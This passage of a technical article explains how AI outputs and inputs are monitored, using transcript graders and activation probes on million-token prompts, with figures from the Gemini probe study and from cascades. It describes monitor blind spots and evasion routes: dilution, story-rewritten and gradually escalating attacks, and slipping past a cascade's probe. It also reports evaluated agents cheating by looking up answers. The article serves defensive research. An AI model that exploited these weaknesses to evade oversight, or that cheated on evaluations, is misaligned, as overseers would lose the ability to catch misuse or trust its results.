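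Docent can also write a report on a whole collection, and it records each reading step so that users can trace a claim back to the original runs. According to the guide *Docent Agent*, each step can cite only the material it received directly. A step that works from earlier summaries therefore cites those summaries, and the user has to go back through the earlier steps to reach the transcript.

UK AISI worked with the software developer Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, the open-source tool that Dubois and colleagues used. It can scan thousands of transcripts, split those too long for the grader's context window, and compare the grader's verdicts with human labels (Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*). In October 2026 the institute introduced Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

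CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too many transcripts to search by hand for cheating, so it used language models to review them. The review found agents looking up the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

There is little published evidence on the tools' accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, includes a human check of Docent's flags. On one benchmark, 87% of the 49 flags checked were correct, and on another, all 31 were. With only 31 flags, the true accuracy could still be about 89%. The researchers didn't measure how many problems Docent missed, because false alarms were much easier to check in such long, complex transcripts. A test of the refusal grader built with Inspect Scout did cover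 misses, but a good score on refusals is little evidence of how well the same tool would find a subtle deception.

### When the grader shares the model's blind spots

The case for using these tools anyway is strongest when they find something, because people can check the finding. If a grader cites the message in which an agent deletes a customer's database, anyone can read that message and confirm what happened, however unreliable the grader is in general. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators looking for such rare events should focus on reducing misses, since people can easily weed out a few false alarms. They also point out that a test score can't show how an agent reached its result. When they analysed transcripts from a customer-service test for airline agents, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the best agents look much less reliable than they were.

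A result that finds no harm deserves less trust, particularly if the grader resembles the tested model. Dubois and colleagues warn that graders sometimes favour their own answers or those of similar models. Models with similar training may also miss the same kinds of harm. Google's automated red-teaming carries this risk too, because it used Gemini models to judge other Gemini models.

Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two graders each miss 20% of harmful passages independently, both will miss only 4%. If they have trouble with the same passages, both could miss as many as 20%. Agreement between them doesn't show which is the case. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports an agreement score of 0.82 between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on one of its rubrics, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, and the two models come from different companies,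 but they could still have agreed on some wrong verdicts.

A more direct test is to plant passages that the tested model is known to mishandle and see whether the grader misses them more often than other harmful passages. The fragmented requests of Fu and colleagues would suit this well, but they gave their grader the original request, and the tester would need to withhold it. In an ordinary archive nobody can supply that request, so the grader would have to infer the aim from the same scattered fragments as the model it is judging.

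## Reading the model's internal activations across long inputs

A grader has to process an input again after the tested model has processed it. An activation probe avoids most of that work by reusing numbers the model has already computed. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers tested probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Their chosen design missed 3% of the hacking requests planted in computer code, while the simplest design missed 99%.

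### From one vector per token to one verdict

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector for every token. These vectors, each a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, are the model's activations. A token's vector also reflects the text before it, so the word "shell" gets a different vector in a hacking manual than in a guide to beaches.

The simplest probe gives each token a score. It takes the token's vector from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the vector were (2, −1, 3) and the weights were (1, 2, 1), the score would be 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. Developers leave the language model unchanged and use labelled examples to adjust the probe's weights until harmful inputs tend to score above a threshold and harmless ones below it.

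The probe then has to combine all the token scores into one. With *s*₁ to *s*ₙ as the scores of an input's *n* tokens, the main options are:

| Method | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Averaging | (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* |
| Attention weighting | (*a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) |
| Maximum | The largest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ |
| Maximum of rolling averages | The largest average of any ten tokens in a row |

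In attention weighting, the probe calculates each token's weight as *a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *x*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the same vector and *q* is a second set of learned numbers. Tokens that resemble the important parts of the training examples then count for more.

Reading activations takes very little computing because the model has already produced them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes use roughly a million times less computing than similar language-model monitors. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the inputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

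A probe needs access to the model's internals. Google can run one on Gemini, but the outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had only black-box access, so they could not have run one.

### How a million tokens can hide 500

Suppose a million-token input contains a harmful passage of 500 tokens. A probe gives each of those tokens a score of +10 and every other token −0.1, and it flags any input that scores above zero. (These numbers are invented.) The average is

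(500 × 10 − 999,500 × 0.1) / 1,000,000 ≈ −0.095

so the averaging probe doesn't flag the input, although it scored every harmful token correctly. The same probe would flag the same passage in any input shorter than about 50,500 tokens. A tester who stopped at 50,000 would see nothing wrong.

Attention weighting can fix this if the harmful tokens get enough weight. Here they would need about 20 times the weight of the others to bring the total above zero. In a 10,000-token input, the same passage would push even the plain average above zero, so a probe trained on short inputs can classify them correctly without learning to weight harmful tokens so heavily.

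Taking the maximum solves the dilution problem completely, since one token at +10 is enough however long the input is. But it also gives every harmless token a chance to set off a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by mistake, and these mistakes are independent, the share of harmless million-token inputs that the probe flags is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Only 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts would contain a false spike. To keep the share to 1% for million-token prompts, false spikes would have to occur no more than once per 100 million tokens.

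A rolling average is a compromise that ignores a single high-scoring token but still catches a long run of them. Suppose the average is taken over ten tokens and the alarm threshold is 5. One token scoring +10 among nine scoring −0.1 gives an average of 0.91, which raises no alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +10, give an average of 10. With these scores, at least six of the ten tokens would have to be high to trigger the alarm.

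That works well against isolated mistakes, but real mistakes often come in clusters. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes raise false alarms when harmless expert discussions use the same terms as weapons requests. The paper's probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens each, and its training penalises uneven scores on harmless text. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. The weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on inputs of a million tokens.

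### Testing probes at full length

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the test with million-token prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because someone checking their own code for weaknesses may write almost the same prompt as someone planning to exploit them.

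Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs: 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Each of the more complex probes passes the vectors through a small neural network before scoring. These probes also use several sets of weights, called heads, and add up the heads' results.

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of short prompts. They used the same set to choose the threshold, counting a false alarm on an everyday prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

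To build harmless long inputs, the researchers took ordinary coding requests from user traffic, with personal information removed, and asked Gemini to recall public code repositories on related subjects. They added this code before or after the request until the prompt was close to the model's limit. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

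They gave the same prompts to three Gemini models working as graders.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling probe (the selected design) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
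| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The averaging and attention probes behaved much as the dilution calculation predicts. Both caught most of the short attacks, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have thought they worked. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long inputs, but the attention probe in this table raised none and missed nearly everything.)

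The 20-head maximum probe had the opposite problem. It flagged only about 1% of everyday short prompts but 82% of the harmless long ones. The researchers set the threshold on short prompts, and a higher threshold for long inputs would remove some of these false alarms. A version of the maximum probe without the extra heads flagged 7.76%.

Cunningham and colleagues had proposed another remedy, a running average in which each new token's score counts for half. A single token scoring +10 would still raise the average to nearly 5, so this method behaves much like taking the maximum. In Google DeepMind's test, it missed 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the harmless long inputs.

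The rolling probe did about as well as the best grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It missed half as many long attacks, but that difference could be chance. The published percentages fit a test of about 231 long attacks, of which the probe would have missed seven and Flash 14. The probe also raised slightly more false alarms on the 812 harmless inputs, about ten compared with Flash's six.

The comparison also depends on the threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers counted missed attacks as one-fifth as serious. With a threshold chosen under that weighting, the rolling probe flagged only 0.37% of harmless long inputs but missed 9.96% of long attacks, more than Flash did. Across all nine test sets, the probe's weighted error was slightly higher than Flash's (2.64% versus 2.04%), but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

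Flash-Lite missed about one short attack in nine and more than half of the long ones, although it can accept the whole prompt, which is a reason for caution about cheap graders. The two sets contain different requests, so small differences between the columns mean little, but Flash-Lite's gap is much too large to dismiss. Model size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Pro missed more attacks than Flash at both lengths.

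Other evidence on how to combine scores comes from much shorter texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways to detect made-up facts in models' answers. When the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the advantage of using the maximum score over the average grew on two of three models, from 8.1 to 12.1 points on one of them, and shrank slightly on the third.

### Why not train on long inputs?

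Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long inputs. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long inputs. The same basic design had missed 88% of long attacks after training on short inputs, so it could handle long inputs once it was trained on suitable examples.

However, the training cost 22 times as much because of the volume of data. If each token produces a vector of 5,000 two-byte numbers, a million-token input produces ten gigabytes of data, and a thousand such inputs produce ten terabytes. That does not fit in the memory of the processors doing the training, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

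The researchers trained every design 100 times, so a factor of 22 mattered a lot to them. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, to test about 2,500 probe designs automatically. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take maxima. The best of these missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs.

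The extra resources may well be justified for a company that has already chosen a design and needs one good probe. The rolling probe's main advantage is that developers can improve it quickly using short examples. They still need to test it on long inputs, because they could not have seen the difference between 3% and 88% in the short-input results.

### Sending uncertain cases to a grader

Because most users are not attackers, even a false positive rate of 1.23% would make most flagged inputs false alarms. If ten in a million long inputs are attacks, the rolling probe would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 12,300 harmless inputs. Blocking those inputs would annoy many customers, and people couldn't read them all.

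A cascade uses the probe to decide which inputs need a closer look. In Google DeepMind's version, the probe has two thresholds. Inputs below the lower one count as harmless, inputs above the upper one count as harmful, and a grader decides the cases in between. The average cost per input is

cost of the probe + share sent to the grader × cost of the grader

Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by having the probe send about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though an appendix to their paper gives about 3%. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone. Another setting made fewer errors than Flash alone at around one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving justifies combining the two even if accuracy stays the same.

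Adding a weaker detector can improve on the stronger one alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two make different mistakes, so the probe screens out many harmless inputs that the grader would have flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study using Anthropic's models, supports this explanation. Its probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did.

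In the example with a million inputs, suppose Flash rechecks everything that the probe flags. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the 12,300 false alarms would fall to about 90, and the system would still catch about nine of the ten attacks. The real gain would be smaller because some inputs, such as legitimate code for testing a network's defences, could cause errors in both detectors.

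Anthropic uses a similar arrangement, described in its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for its previous system. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic gives no breakdown by input length, so the rate on the few very long inputs could be much higher than this average.

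Google also uses probes. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the cyber-misuse probes now running in versions of Gemini available to users, but they don't say which versions or how often the probes raise an alarm in practice. Google DeepMind had already decided to keep protections against cyber misuse in place for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Attacks on the probe itself

In a cascade, an attacker can bypass the grader by finding wording that the probe scores very low, a weakness that a single grader doesn't have. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could help attackers for this reason. They hadn't tested their own probes against people trying to get past them.

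Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than a model's final output, because an attacker can't easily control the model's internal activations. Google DeepMind's results give this only mixed support:

| Type of attack | Missed by rolling probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks added to harmful requests | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.25% | 13.51% |
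| Requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as a story | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe did better than Flash against published tricks but about half as well against the other two types. Its training included only 41 conversations, which may partly explain the weaker result. For the stories, the researchers used a grader to check that the model's answer was still harmful, because the rewriting could have turned an attack into an innocent request.

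A determined attacker would probably do better than Gemini did in these tests, because Gemini wrote each story in a single attempt, without learning from failures. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the attacking model see whether its earlier attempts had worked, but this helped less than repeating the first attempt several times. People may be better at learning from failure, and they can try again as often as they like. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

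The study's long-input results have other limits. The main experiments cover only cyber misuse. An appendix tests the designs on 12 other classification tasks, with training and test examples of the same kind, and there the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any, so a developer working in another domain can't assume that the rolling design is best. The researchers trained each design many times, and the results varied enough that they couldn't tell which of the leading designs was best. In simulated repeats of the selection process, the rolling probe beat the final AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time.

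The planted requests were also intact and appeared at only three positions, which the published figures don't separate. A rolling probe treats every window alike, so position may matter less than it does for a grader, but the model's vectors could still change with position. The fragmented requests of Fu and colleagues, in which no single passage states the hidden aim, would be a harder test. The vectors at the final question might reveal that aim if the model infers it there, but otherwise there may be nothing for the probe to detect.

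The study also covers only prompts. A probe that detects a harmful request doesn't show whether the model refused it. To find that out, developers would have to train a probe on the model's answers, which Kramár and colleagues leave to future work.

### What a probe can't discover

A cyber-misuse probe does not detect other harms. For example, it would miss a leak of personal data from elsewhere in the input because it was not trained to recognise leaks. A grader that checks only for a planted request would also miss the leak, but one with a broader rubric might mention it.

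Even within one category, a probe may miss kinds of failure that its training left out. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. On real conversations of kinds they hadn't trained on, probes for high-stakes situations scored 0.87 and probes for harmful replies 0.75, but probes for whether a reply follows the user's instructions scored only 0.59. For example, a probe that had learned to recognise unjustified refusals might be poor at recognising answers that contradict a document the user supplied.

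Adding a known kind of failure is fairly easy. Checkervarty found that about ten generated examples of a kind were typically enough to get half of the possible improvement. It is harder to know which kinds to include, so someone still has to find new failures by reading answers, running graders or investigating complaints. The conversations in this study were at most 1,024 tokens long, and long inputs may produce failures that short ones never do.

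Activations might reveal things that the text doesn't, such as a model's hidden reasons for an answer. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea by training monitors to detect when a user's hint or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's original activations, while others used activations from a second run in which the model processed a reworded or reformatted version of the exchange.

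The original activations improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014 on the same scale. Most of the useful information was therefore available to anyone who could run the text through the model again. The advantage was larger when rewording the prompt would have changed the model's answer. These monitors were more elaborate than ordinary probes and the models gave one-word answers, so the results may not apply to long tasks. They do suggest that, for now, the strongest reason to use a probe is that it takes little compute.

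Probes can also go out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model often makes an existing probe unreliable, while compressing the model without changing its behaviour usually does little damage. After fine-tuning, the information is often still in the activations, but the probe's weights no longer match it. Developers can sometimes correct this without new labelled examples, but they first have to notice it, which can be hard because a probe that has stopped working may just raise fewer alarms. Rerunning the probe after each update on a fixed set of long inputs with planted attacks would reveal the problem.
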